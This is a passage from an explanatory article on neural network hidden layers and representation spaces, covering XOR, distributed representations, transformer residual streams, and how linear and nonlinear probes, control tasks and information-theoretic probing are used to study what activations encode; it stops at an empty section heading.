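# Representation spaces and hidden layers in neural networks: what intermediate activations encode and how they are probed

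## Hidden layers and the spaces their activations form

An artificial neural network computes its answer in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and produces another list, which the next layer takes in. The first list describes the input, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and the last gives the answer, such as a score for each possible label. Nobody chooses the lists in between. They result from the network's internal settings, which training adjusts until the answers come out right. These intermediate lists contain hundreds or thousands of unlabelled decimals.

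Those decimals must carry information about the input, because the later layers receive nothing else. The list of numbers that one layer produces for one input is an *activation vector*. A list of n numbers specifies a point in n-dimensional space, much as two numbers specify a point on a map, so each layer has a *representation space* in which every possible activation vector is a point. A photograph sent through a twenty-layer network produces twenty points, one in each layer's space. Researchers study where these points lie and how they move when the input changes in some property that people can name (a *concept*), such as the tense of a sentence.

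### What a layer computes

A layer consists of units, or neurons. Each neuron multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias) and applies a fixed function σ to the total. The whole layer's output is h = σ(Wx + b), where x is the incoming vector, each row of the matrix W holds one neuron's weights, and b holds the biases. σ is often ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. σ has to be nonlinear, because if its graph were a straight line, two layers in a row would reduce to one matrix multiplication plus a constant, which a single layer could compute.

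A hidden layer is any layer between a network's input and its output. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams used the word "hidden" in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986), which describes a training procedure that works backwards from the output error to a correction for every weight. Their book chapter of the same year, *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, explains that a network without hidden units has no internal representation. It has to rely on the coding supplied by the outside world, so it maps similar inputs to similar outputs, which is a handicap when two similar inputs need different outputs.

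The smallest case of this is exclusive or (XOR), which takes two binary inputs and returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1. If the four possible inputs are drawn as the corners of a square, the two that should return 1 are diagonally opposite, and no straight line separates them from the other two. To prove this, suppose w1·x1 + w2·x2 exceeds some threshold c exactly when XOR is 1. At (0,0) the weighted sum is 0 and must not exceed c, so c cannot be negative. The inputs (1,0) and (0,1) require both w1 and w2 to exceed c. Their sum then exceeds 2c, which is at least c, so the weighted sum at (1,1) exceeds the threshold even though XOR is 0 there.

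Now add a hidden layer of two neurons, h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1).

| Input (x1, x2) | Before ReLU | After ReLU (h1, h2) | h1 − 2·h2 | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, −1) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | 0 | 0 |

In the hidden space, the line h1 − 2·h2 = 0.5 has the XOR-1 inputs on one side and the XOR-0 inputs on the other. The classes are now *linearly separable*, meaning that a line, or a flat boundary in higher dimensions, can divide them. The textbook survey *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022) splits this transformation into two steps, both visible in the table. The weights first merge the two inputs with answer 1, leaving three points in a row that no line can divide correctly because the merged point is in the middle. The activation function then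 moves the points out of alignment so that a line can separate the classes. In this example, it changes only one number, the −1 in the first row.

These weights are one solution among several. In *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026), the two hidden units compute OR and NAND (true unless both inputs are 1) instead, which places the four inputs at different points. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026), Theiss, Saxe and colleagues started gradient descent from random weights and obtained six distinct two-neuron ReLU networks for XOR. The six fall into two families, and the similarities among the four hidden points in one family are nearly uncorrelated with those in the other.

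Networks that compute the same function can arrange their hidden activations differently. In the example, doubling the incoming weights and bias of h2 and halving its outgoing weight from −2 to −1 leaves the output the same for every input. But the point for (1,1) moves from (2,1) to (2,2), and its distance from the merged point grows from √2 to √5. Theiss and colleagues proved that weight changes that preserve the function affect the hidden activations only by adding, duplicating or rescaling neurons' responses. With spare neurons, two networks that compute exactly the same function can have nearly uncorrelated similarity patterns. The distance between two points therefore depends on the particular set of weights, and drawing conclusions about the computation from it requires further argument.

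### Directions and principal components

Dot products and cosines help describe positions in spaces with too many dimensions to draw. The *dot product* of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For example, (1,0)·(2,1) = 1×2 + 0×1 = 2. Dividing this by the product of the vectors' lengths gives the *cosine* of the angle between them, here 2/√5, or about 0.89. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles.

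A *direction* is a vector of length 1, and the dot product of an activation vector with it gives the activation's position along that direction. In the XOR example, one such direction is d = (1, −2)/√5. The merged point for the inputs with answer 1 is at about 0.45 along d, and the other two points are at 0, so the position along d is enough to recover the answer. The direction d represents the concept "exactly one input is on", and it isn't aligned with either neuron's axis.

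In a real network, researchers do not know d in advance. They can look for informative directions without labels by using *principal component analysis*, which collects many activation vectors, finds the direction along which they vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. (In matrix terms, the components are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, ordered by eigenvalue.) A direction of large variation is not necessarily informative, as the four XOR points show. Their first component accounts for 93 per cent of the variance, but along it the points with answer 1 lie between the two with answer 0, so no single cut-off separates the classes. The second component, which accounts for the remaining 7 per cent, does separate them.

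### Why one neuron need not stand for one concept

*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) distinguishes between local and distributed representations. A local representation uses one unit for each entity. In a *distributed representation*, a pattern of activity over many units stands for each entity, and each unit takes part in representing many entities, so reading a hidden layer by giving each neuron its own label can mislead.

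Their main argument for distributed patterns was that such patterns help a network generalise. Suppose a network learns that chimpanzees like onions by changing the weights on the connections that leave the active units. If the pattern for gorillas shares many of those units, the same changes make the network more likely to infer that gorillas like onions too. With one unit per animal, this doesn't happen unless the designer adds a mechanism for it. The benefit depends on similar things having similar patterns, and in earlier demonstrations the experimenter had picked the patterns by hand.

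In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) let training determine which features the hidden units encoded. He used two family trees of identical shape, one with twelve English people and one with twelve Italians, and wrote their 104 facts in the form "Colin, has-aunt, ?". Each person was represented at the input by a single active unit out of 24, so every two people were equally dissimilar. This input then passed through a layer of only six units. Hinton trained the network on 100 of the facts and inspected the weights into those six units. Unit 1 mainly distinguished English from Italian. Unit 2 tracked generation, with an intermediate activity level for the middle one, and unit 6 tracked the branch of the family. None of these properties appeared in the facts given to the network. Because most of the other units ignored nationality, an English person had nearly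 the same activation vector as the Italian in the same position in the other tree.

No unit encoded the person's sex, which surprised Hinton at first. He reasoned that every relationship word in the set (uncle, niece and so on) already fixes the sex of the answer, so the sex of the first person is redundant. A hidden layer tends to encode information that helps with the task, which can exclude properties that people would list first. On the four facts left out of training, the network got all four right in one run and three in a second. Because the two runs give only eight test cases, the weights are more interesting evidence than the test results.

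Hinton's network is only mildly distributed, because it represents each person as a pattern over six units but some properties still have their own unit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on network internals, reports that individual neurons in larger networks often respond strongly to several concepts that people would consider unrelated. This happens in part because networks store more features than their spaces have dimensions, which is called superposition. Researchers have therefore moved from studying single neurons to studying directions and other shapes in the whole space.

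Elman (1991), in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, trained a network to process sentences one word at a time and predict the next word. The network was *recurrent*, meaning that at each step its 70 hidden units received the new word and a copy of their own previous activations, so the hidden state could carry information forward. The vocabulary had 23 items (nouns, verbs, "who" and a full stop), and the input code did not indicate which words were nouns or which were plural. Elman generated the sentences from a small grammar that allowed relative clauses inside relative clauses. He trained the network in four phases with a growing share of complex sentences, because earlier attempts with the full mixture from the start had failed. On new sentences, the cosine between the network's predictions and the true next-word probabilities averaged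 0.85.

To predict the correct verb after "boy who boys chase", a network has to retain the singular number of the main subject while processing the plural words that follow. Elman froze the weights, recorded the hidden vectors and computed their principal components. He then compared "boy who boys chase chases boy" with "boys who boys chase chase boy", neither of which had occurred in training. Along the second component, the paths of the two sentences diverged at the first noun, stayed separate through the identical relative clause, and converged at the main verb, after which the subject's number no longer mattered. In the plane of components 1 and 3, verbs that require an object, allow one or forbid one occupied different regions. In the plane of components 1 and 11, clauses followed the same basic path, with each embedded clause shifted slightly from the clause that contained it. The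 shifts became unreliable after about three levels of embedding.

Such plots take a lot of searching to find. Elman examined the paths along various components and plotted those, such as component 11, that showed something. He noted that a linear method may give an incomplete picture of a nonlinear computation. He also noticed that the network's hidden state distinguished two successive relative clauses although the prediction task did not require it, so a representation space can contain information that does not serve the task.

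### One point per token and layer

Most current language models are *transformers*, which process all the words of a text in parallel. The text is first split into a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. In an example from Keller and Eisenmann's *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a common method splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". A learned table then assigns each token a starting vector, called its embedding.

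From there on the model keeps one running vector per token, the *residual stream*, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. A transformer therefore produces one point for each token at each layer. Ten tokens in a model with 32 layers leave 330 points, counting the embeddings. Each layer makes two additions, which Barez and colleagues write, leaving aside a rescaling step, as

h′ = h + Attention(h)

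h_new = h′ + FeedForward(h′)

The attention step moves information between tokens. Learned matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The model takes the dot product of one token's query with the keys of that token and the earlier ones, rescales the results, and converts them into positive weights that sum to 1. The token receives the weighted sum of the values, multiplied by another matrix. Several of these operations, called heads, run in parallel, and the model adds their results. Keller and Eisenmann illustrate the effect with the word "bat". Its starting vector may include components for both the animal and the sport, and if "baseball" appears earlier in the text, attention can remove the animal component.

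The feed-forward step then processes each token separately. It is a small network like the one in the XOR example, with one hidden layer that is usually much wider than the residual stream. Researchers can take activation vectors from this hidden layer, from single attention heads or from the residual stream. Because layers only add to the residual stream, its value at any depth is the embedding plus the sum of the outputs of all earlier layers.

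According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a token's vector at the first layer encodes little more than which token it is. At the last layer, multiplying the vector by a fixed *unembedding matrix* gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model predicts the next token from these scores. The layers in between convert the first kind of vector into the second, and there is no fixed mapping from their activations to meanings.

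### What a later layer can and cannot add

A deeper layer cannot contain more information about the input than the earlier layer it is computed from, even though deeper layers support more sophisticated answers. This follows from the *data-processing inequality*, a basic theorem of information theory. Let X be the input, A the activations of one layer, and B the activations of a later layer that depends on the input only through A. Then I(X; B) ≤ I(X; A), where I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. The same holds for any property of the input, so if A leaves the tense of a sentence uncertain, further computation on A cannot settle it.

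In the XOR network, four equally likely inputs carry 2 bits of information. The hidden layer merges two of the inputs and carries 1.5 bits, and the output carries 1 bit. All three layers carry exactly 1 bit about the XOR answer, but the answer is easier to extract from the hidden layer than from the raw input. A straight line can classify all four cases correctly in the hidden layer, but at most three in the raw input.

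In a transformer, the inequality applies to a layer's vectors for all tokens taken together. A single token's vector can gain information from layer to layer because attention brings it in from other tokens. For example, attention can add information about baseball to the vector for "bat", which initially has none. A recurrent hidden state gains information because a new word arrives at every step.

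The pixels of a photograph already contain everything a network will extract about the dog in it, so the mere presence of dog information at layer 20 is not a discovery. Following an argument by David Kirsh, Elman wrote in 1991 that information in the same form may be easily accessible to one processing system and inaccessible to another, so whether information is explicit depends on both the data and the system that reads it. Any claim that a layer encodes a concept therefore has to specify what reads the activations. The usual choice is a *probe*, a small model trained to predict the concept from the activation vectors of a frozen network.

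## How a probe is trained

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the middle layers of a language model encode the tense of a sentence. She collects sentences, labels each one past or present, runs them through the model and saves the activation vectors from one layer. Then she trains a small classifier to predict the label from the vector, and measures its accuracy on sentences she didn't use for training.

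*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes this set-up with two functions. The network f maps an input x to an output, and f_l(x) is its activation vector at layer l. The probe g maps f_l(x) to a prediction of some property z. The two functions can perform different tasks. For example, f might classify the sentiment of a text while g predicts parts of speech. The probe's score depends on the network, the network's training data, the probe and the probe's data. A statement like "layer 12 encodes tense with 90 per cent accuracy" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the probe and its data.

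### Where the method came from

Belinkov traces the method to Köhn (2015) and to Gupta and colleagues (2015), who trained classifiers on word embeddings to predict grammatical and semantic properties of the words. This gave a more detailed picture than earlier work, which had evaluated embeddings only by measuring the performance of larger systems that used them. Shi, Padhi and Knight (2016) applied the idea to the hidden states of a recurrent translation network to find out how much syntax it had learned, even though nobody had built grammar into it. Groups led by Ettinger, Adi and Conneau did the same for vectors that represent whole sentences. The properties tested in these early studies included syntactic categories, semantic roles and sentence length.

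The name "probe" comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), a paper on image classifiers. With the data-processing inequality in mind, Alain and Bengio fitted a linear classifier at every layer to measure how easy the layer's information is to use, rather than how much information it contains.

Training a probe should not change the layer it measures. Ordinarily, a classifier attached to a hidden layer sends corrections back into that layer during training, which would reshape the layer to suit the probe. Alain and Bengio, who compared their probes to thermometers, blocked these corrections at the point of attachment, so the probe's errors changed only the probe's own weights. Most later work probes a finished network whose weights stay fixed, so no block is needed.

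Their probes predicted the same image classes as the network itself, but they noted that a probe can be trained to predict any other labels. Most probing of language models uses other labels.

### Choosing the concept and the inputs

The training labels have to be correct, and the inputs should differ in little besides the concept being probed. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for a representation of truth in the LLaMA-2 language models. They wrote simple statements from fixed templates, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", and kept to facts that the models had very likely learned. A probe trained on obscure facts could fail simply because the model hadn't learned them.

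A template can also tie the concept to another property of the text. In a true statement about a city, the city and the country are closely associated, so a probe could score well by detecting that association. Marks and Tegmark therefore added negated statements, which reverse the relation. For example, "The city of Paris is not in France" is false even though the two names are closely associated. The correlation between truth and the log probability that the largest model assigned to the text was 0.85 for the plain city statements and −0.63 for the negated ones. A probe trained on both sets together can't do well by tracking how probable the text is.

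A probe can also be trained to predict a number. In *Behavior and Representation in Open-Weight Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization*, Da Ros, Di Gaspero and Roitero (2025) gave five language models descriptions of problems such as colouring a graph or packing a knapsack. They trained probes to predict quantities like the number of nodes or the density of the graph. Ordinary scripts could compute these quantities exactly, so the labels did not depend on human judgement.

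### Which activation vectors to store

Fitting a probe takes many passes over the data, but because the network is frozen, each input needs to go through it only once. Storing the activations and reusing them saves a lot of time. Alain and Bengio could run about 100 images per second through the image classifier ResNet-50, but could read stored activations from disk for about 6,000 images per second.

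A language model produces a vector for every token at every layer, and the researcher has to choose which ones to train the probe on. For a property of a word, the obvious choice is the vector at that word. Probing for a property of a whole sentence requires the vector at a late token, because attention draws only on earlier tokens, so the vector at the first word of a statement can't encode whether the statement is true.

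Vectors taken from neighbouring tokens can cluster differently. Marks and Tegmark used the vector at the punctuation mark that ends each statement, because swapping activations between true and false statements had led them to that region. When they used the last word instead, the top principal components sometimes grouped statements by that word. For example, all the statements ending in "China" clustered together, whether or not they were true.

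The alternative is to combine all the tokens. Da Ros and colleagues compared three ways of turning a text into one vector: the average over tokens, the maximum of each coordinate over tokens, and the vector at the end-of-sequence token. A researcher can use the average without knowing where the information is, but averaging dilutes anything confined to a few tokens. If a concept shifts the vector at one token out of 50, the average moves by a fiftieth of that shift. Averaging helps with something spread over the whole text, such as its language, because variation from token to token partly cancels. The network doesn't normally produce the average or the maximum at any token, so if a probe succeeds with one of them, the researcher still doesn't know which token carries the concept.

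A probe's result also depends on the layer it reads. Da Ros and colleagues used only the final layer, whose output the model converts into scores for the next token. Even if a probe does poorly there, a middle layer may encode the property more clearly. Researchers usually fit a separate probe at every layer, and Barez and colleagues recommend reporting the trend across layers as well as the best score.

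### Splitting the data

The researcher fits the probe on a training set, adjusts its settings on a validation set and reports its accuracy on a test set. How she divides the examples among these sets determines what the test measures.

A random split by example may put "The city of Paris is in France" in the training set and "The city of Lyon is in France" in the test set. Good accuracy then shows that the probe works on new statements of the same kind, but a probe that had learned something peculiar to statements about cities would also score well. With a split by topic, the probe might train on statements about cities and be tested on translations of Spanish words. Marks and Tegmark tested this kind of transfer. Scores on a new topic are usually more informative if the claim is about truth in general. Under either split, near-duplicates such as a statement and its paraphrase should stay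 on the same side.

Choosing the best layer by its test score inflates the result. If a useless probe guesses between two equally common labels on 100 test examples, its accuracy varies around 50 per cent with a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of 33 such probes, one for each layer of a typical model, would average about 60 per cent if their errors were independent. Errors at neighbouring layers are correlated, so the real inflation is smaller. Choosing the layer on the validation set avoids this problem. Barez and colleagues also ask researchers to repeat the whole procedure with different random seeds and splits, because a single split can give a good result by chance.

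### More dimensions than examples

Activation vectors often have more dimensions than there are labelled examples. A linear probe on vectors of 4,096 numbers has 4,097 adjustable parameters, one weight per dimension and a bias. Fitting the labels of 500 examples exactly means solving 500 equations in 4,097 unknowns. Unless the vectors are arranged in some special way, a solution exists for any labels, even ones assigned by coin flips, so perfect accuracy on the training set is not evidence that the activations encode the labelled property.

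The best way to reduce overfitting is to collect more examples, but this is often expensive. Another way is *regularisation*, a penalty on large weights that keeps the probe from relying on coordinates that help only a little. In their small example, Alain and Bengio used *early stopping*, which ends the fitting when accuracy on the validation set stops improving.

A researcher can also shorten the vectors. Some early layers of the image classifier Inception v3 produce a few million numbers per image, and a single probe on such a layer would take up gigabytes, more than the whole network. Alain and Bengio kept 1,000 randomly chosen coordinates per layer. They admitted this was not quite fair, because one layer might lose three quarters of its coordinates and another more than 99 per cent. For ResNet-50 they summarised each channel of the image by pooling over its height and width. Da Ros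 and colleagues, who had between 223 and 440 examples per type of puzzle, projected their vectors onto at most 128 principal components before fitting the linear probe. As in the XOR example, the concept may lie along a component with little variance, and the projection may discard it.

### Four kinds of probe

In the formulas below, h is an activation vector, y its label, w a vector of weights and b a bias.

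*Logistic regression* is the default for a concept with two classes. It converts a weighted sum into a probability:

p(y = 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Training a probe means choosing w and b to minimise the average of −log p(correct label), usually plus a penalty λ‖w‖². For more than two classes, Alain and Bengio used softmax(Wh + b), which computes one score per class and rescales the exponentials of the scores so that they sum to 1. This minimisation problem is convex, so every local minimum is also a global minimum, and a difference between two layers' results is unlikely to come from bad luck in the fitting. If a flat boundary separates the training classes perfectly and there is no penalty, the weights grow without limit while their direction converges to that of the boundary with the widest margin.

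*Ridge regression* suits concepts that are numbers, such as a birth year. It minimises

Σ (w·h_i + b − y_i)² + α‖w‖²

and, once the data are centred on zero, has the exact solution

w = (HᵀH + αI)⁻¹Hᵀy

where H has one row per example, y now lists all the labels and I is the identity matrix. The solution takes one step of linear algebra, which is convenient for someone who needs hundreds of probes. With more dimensions than examples, the matrix HᵀH has no inverse, and adding αI repairs that. Da Ros and colleagues set α to 10. The effect of a given α depends on the scale of the activations and on the number of examples, so it is better to choose it on validation data than to copy it from another study.

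The *difference of class means* needs no optimisation at all:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Here μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the average activation vectors of the positive and negative examples. The probe computes θ·h and compares it with a cut-off, such as the value halfway between the two means. It has no penalty to tune and works with few examples. Researchers also use it to find directions for editing activations, since Marks and Tegmark report that edits along its direction change the model's output more than edits along directions from other probes. When the test data resemble the training data, researchers replace θ with Σ⁻¹θ, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations within the classes. This is Fisher's *linear discriminant analysis* from 1936, and no classifier does better if both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance. Σ is hard to estimate because it has more than 8 million distinct entries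 for vectors of 4,096 numbers.

A *one-hidden-layer probe* can detect concepts that no weighted sum reveals:

ŷ = w₂·ReLU(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

A probe with a hidden layer could read XOR from the raw inputs, where every linear probe fails. The version Da Ros and colleagues used has 128 hidden units, which gives it about 525,000 parameters on vectors of 4,096 numbers, against 4,097 for a linear probe. Alain and Bengio considered probes with hidden layers premature, because fitting them is no longer a convex problem. Belinkov mentions a few studies in which more complex probes scored higher but ranked the representations in much the same order. The reason to use a probe with a hidden layer is a specific suspicion that the concept is present in a nonlinear form. Barez and colleagues advise caution if it succeeds where a linear probe fails, since the probe may itself be computing the concept.

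### When the best direction is not the difference of means

The linear probes above can give different directions for the same concept, even with unlimited data. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the concept has two equally common classes. The activations in each class follow a Gaussian distribution, with mean (1, 0) for the first class and (−1, 0) for the second. Within each class, both neurons have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8. The second neuron has the same distribution in both classes, so on its own it predicts the class no better than chance.

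The difference of means points along (1, 0), so that probe uses only the first neuron and classifies each example by whether its activation is above zero. The activations in each class are Gaussian, with a mean one standard deviation from this cut-off, so the probe is correct 84.1 per cent of the time.

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ turns the direction to (1, −0.8), so the probe now computes h1 − 0.8·h2. The class averages of this score are still 1 and −1, because h2 averages zero in both classes. But the variance drops to 1 + 0.64 − 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36, which gives a standard deviation of 0.6. Each mean is now 1/0.6, or about 1.67, standard deviations from the cut-off, and accuracy rises to 95.2 per cent. The second neuron helps because it shares most of its noise with the first. When h2 is unusually high, h1 is probably too high as well, and subtracting 0.8·h2 removes the part of h1's error that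 h2 predicts.

Ridge regression with labels 1 and −1 gives a direction that ranges between these two solutions, depending on the penalty α. With no penalty the direction is (1, −0.8), and it turns towards (1, 0) as α grows. When α equals the number of examples, the direction is (1, −0.4). The last column of the table shows the results of applying the same probes to new data in which the two neurons are uncorrelated.

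| Probe | Direction | Accuracy, correlation 0.8 | Accuracy, correlation 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | (1, 0) | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Ridge, α = number of examples | (1, −0.4) | 91.7% | 82.3% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | (1, −0.8) | 95.2% | 78.3% |

The most accurate probe on the original data is the least accurate on the new data, because it subtracts noise that is no longer there and so adds noise. This is a reason to drop the Σ⁻¹ correction when a probe trained on one topic has to work on another. The difference of means can also fail, since it includes everything that differs on average between the two classes. If the true statements in a dataset are also longer, its direction mixes truth with length.

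According to Marks and Tegmark, if the direction for truth is not at right angles to the direction for another property that varies in the data, logistic regression tilts away from the truth direction to reduce the interference. This helps it classify, but makes it less reliable for finding which direction represents truth.

### Reading a probe's weights

A neuron can have a large weight in a good probe without carrying the concept. Dalvi and colleagues (2019) used probe weights to pick out individual neurons. In the example above, this method would give the second neuron four fifths of the importance of the first, although the second carries no information about the class by itself.

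Neuroscientists ran into this problem with classifiers that decode brain recordings. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) imagine a surgeon who decides where to cut from a classifier's weights and might remove the wrong tissue. In their simplest example, one sensor records a brain signal plus the heartbeat and another records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal perfectly, so both sensors get weights of equal size even though only the first records the signal. A classifier can also give zero weight to most of the sensors that do contain the signal. A penalty that forces most weights to zero doesn't help, because a probe with few nonzero weights may still extract a signal that is spread over many sensors.

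Their remedy is to convert the weights into what they call an activation pattern, which shows how strongly the extracted signal appears in each coordinate. For a single linear probe the pattern is proportional to

a = Σ_h w

where Σ_h is the covariance matrix of all the activation vectors, with both classes pooled. In the two-neuron example Σ_h has rows (2, 0.8) and (0.8, 1), and multiplying it by (1, −0.8) gives (1.36, 0). The second neuron correctly drops out. For an unpenalised least-squares probe on two classes, the pattern always points along the difference of class means, so the simplest of the four probes already gives the answer to this question.

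Haufe and colleagues also compared weights and patterns on scalp recordings of electrical activity. For five components of the resting rhythm, a single current source in the brain reproduced every pattern with a correlation above 0.96, while the correlations for the weights stayed below 0.56. They add that weights often change considerably between recordings of the same person in one session, while patterns remain fairly stable. But if the probe extracts the concept poorly, the pattern also contains leftover noise, so they suggest checking the probe's accuracy on new data before interpreting the pattern.

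## What a probe's accuracy does and does not show

Suppose a probe correctly labels the part of speech of 97 per cent of the words in new sentences. The layer may arrange its activation vectors by part of speech, so that the probe only has to find the boundaries. But the probe would also score well if the vectors only identified each word and the probe had learned from its training labels which part of speech each word usually has. The labels may also correlate with something else in the data, such as the source of the text, and the probe may be detecting that instead. Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish between these explanations. It also doesn't show whether the network uses the part-of-speech information. Testing that requires interventions, as Tiwari, Davis and colleagues argue in *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026).

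### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging of English news text with 45 tags. Much of this task can be done by memorising words. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns to map the vector for "walk" to "verb" without using any information about the word's role in the sentence.

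A *control task* replaces the real tags with random ones:

1. List every distinct word in the corpus.
2. Draw a random tag for each word, with the tags as common as they are in the real data.
3. Relabel the corpus so that every occurrence of a word has its random tag. If "dog" draws "adverb", it is an adverb in every sentence.
4. Train the same kind of probe on the same activation vectors with the new labels, and measure its accuracy on new sentences.

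The network can't have learned these tags, because they did not exist when it was trained. The probe has to recognise each word from its vector and memorise the word's tag. It can only do this for words in its training set, so the highest possible score is the share of test words that also occur there, plus any correct guesses on the rest. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

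Hewitt and Liang applied this to ELMo, a language model with a layer of word embeddings and two recurrent layers above it. The table gives their results for the first recurrent layer, in per cent. (They computed selectivity before rounding.)

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
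| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probes score almost the same on the real tags. But the probes with 1,000 hidden units can also learn an arbitrary tag for nearly every word, so their 97.3 per cent accuracy on the real tags is weak evidence that the vectors are organised by part of speech. The linear probe's score is harder to explain by memorisation, although its 71.2 per cent accuracy on random tags is still high. With 1,024 numbers in each vector and 45 tags, a linear probe has about 46,000 weights, while the probe with one large hidden layer has more than a million.

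Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units made the probe much more selective and reduced its accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points. Penalising large weights or training on fewer sentences could also help. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was the most popular way of restraining probes, but it did not help the tagging probes with hidden layers.

Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. A linear probe is slightly more accurate on ELMo's first recurrent layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, so a probe on that layer can rely more on word identity.

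This explanation implies that the control score depends on the layer as well as the probe. The control task requires the identity of the word, which the vectors contain, and a layer that made it harder to recover would lower any probe's control score. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises this objection after testing a probe that works by prompting the model. The probe scored 74.48 per cent on random tags, 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This made it the worst probe in the comparison by selectivity, but the paper's other tests contradicted that ranking. Selectivity is therefore better understood as a property of a probe and a layer together. Researchers still use the method. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) subtracts a control-task score from a measure other than accuracy to track how a model learns specific concepts.

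### Untrained networks and words alone

Another check is to probe an untrained network using the real labels. Zhang and Bowman (2018) did this in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, using a recurrent network with random weights. When trained on all the labelled data, their part-of-speech probe was only 3 percentage points less accurate on this network than on their best trained network. The gap was 8 points for a finer set of 1,327 tags, which describe how each word combines with its neighbours.

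A random network has learned no grammar, but its hidden vectors retain information about its input. Each vector is a fixed mixture of the current word and the words around it, and a probe with 1,000 hidden units can memorise which mixtures go with which tags. Zhang and Bowman tested this explanation by training probes to identify a neighbouring word from the hidden vector. The probes did better on the untrained network than on any of the trained ones.

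A probe needs many examples to memorise. When Zhang and Bowman cut the probes' training data to 1 per cent, the untrained network fell behind every trained network on both sets of tags, and even behind a lookup table that gives each word its most frequent tag. The best trained network lost only 2 points on parts of speech.

Such a lookup table is a useful baseline because it shows how well the tags can be predicted from the words alone, without context. On the finer tags it is right 71.6 per cent of the time. Probing results are hard to interpret without such baselines. For example, Hewitt and Liang's linear probe scored 96.3 per cent on an untrained recurrent layer placed on top of ELMo's trained word embeddings. On ELMo's trained first recurrent layer it scored 97.2 per cent, 0.9 points higher than on the untrained layer, and on the trained second layer it scored 0.3 points higher than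 on the untrained layer.

### The argument for the most powerful probe

Control tasks favour probes that memorise poorly. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that researchers should instead use the best-performing probe they can train, however complex.

They define the goal of probing as estimating the mutual information between the tag T and the vector R:

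I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag in bits before seeing the vector, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can compute the second term exactly, but a probe gives an upper bound on it. If the probe assigns probability q to the correct tag, the average of −log₂ q over new data estimates

H_q(T | R) = H(T | R) + KL(p ‖ q)

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, so

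I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

Apart from sampling error, every probe underestimates how much information the vectors carry about a property, and the probe with the lowest loss underestimates it least. In English, the entropy of the part-of-speech tags was 3.61 bits. The best probe on BERT, an early transformer, left 0.23 bits of uncertainty, so BERT's vectors carry at least about 3.38 bits of information about the part of speech.

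Hewitt and Liang asked whether a high score means that the representation encodes linguistic structure or that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a false dichotomy, because a probe can learn to predict tags from a representation only if the representation contains information about them. They also see no reason to penalise a probe for memorising, since people have to memorise words to learn a language.

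They then use the same argument to criticize probing itself. If BERT produces different vectors for every sentence, the sentence can in principle be recovered from its vectors. By the data-processing inequality, the vectors then contain exactly as much information about the tags as the sentence does. This answers "how much syntax does BERT contain?" without training a probe, and the same answer would hold for an untrained network that kept all sentences distinct. With perfect probes, even BERT's advantage over a word-only baseline would measure how much context helps determine a word's part of speech, which is a fact about the language.

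They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one vector regardless of context. For each estimate, they trained 50 probes and kept the one that did best on validation data. For parts of speech, BERT gave the higher estimate in only five of eleven languages, and by less than 9 per cent of H(T). For grammatical relations between words, its estimate was higher in all eleven, by at most 12 per cent. They conclude that a word's part of speech depends too little on context to make a good probing task.

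The theorem holds under its assumption, but most researchers who train probes want to know whether the information is easy to extract, which the theorem does not address. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend that the field develop a rigorous definition of ease of extraction, but they do not attempt one themselves.

### Counting the bits needed to learn the labels

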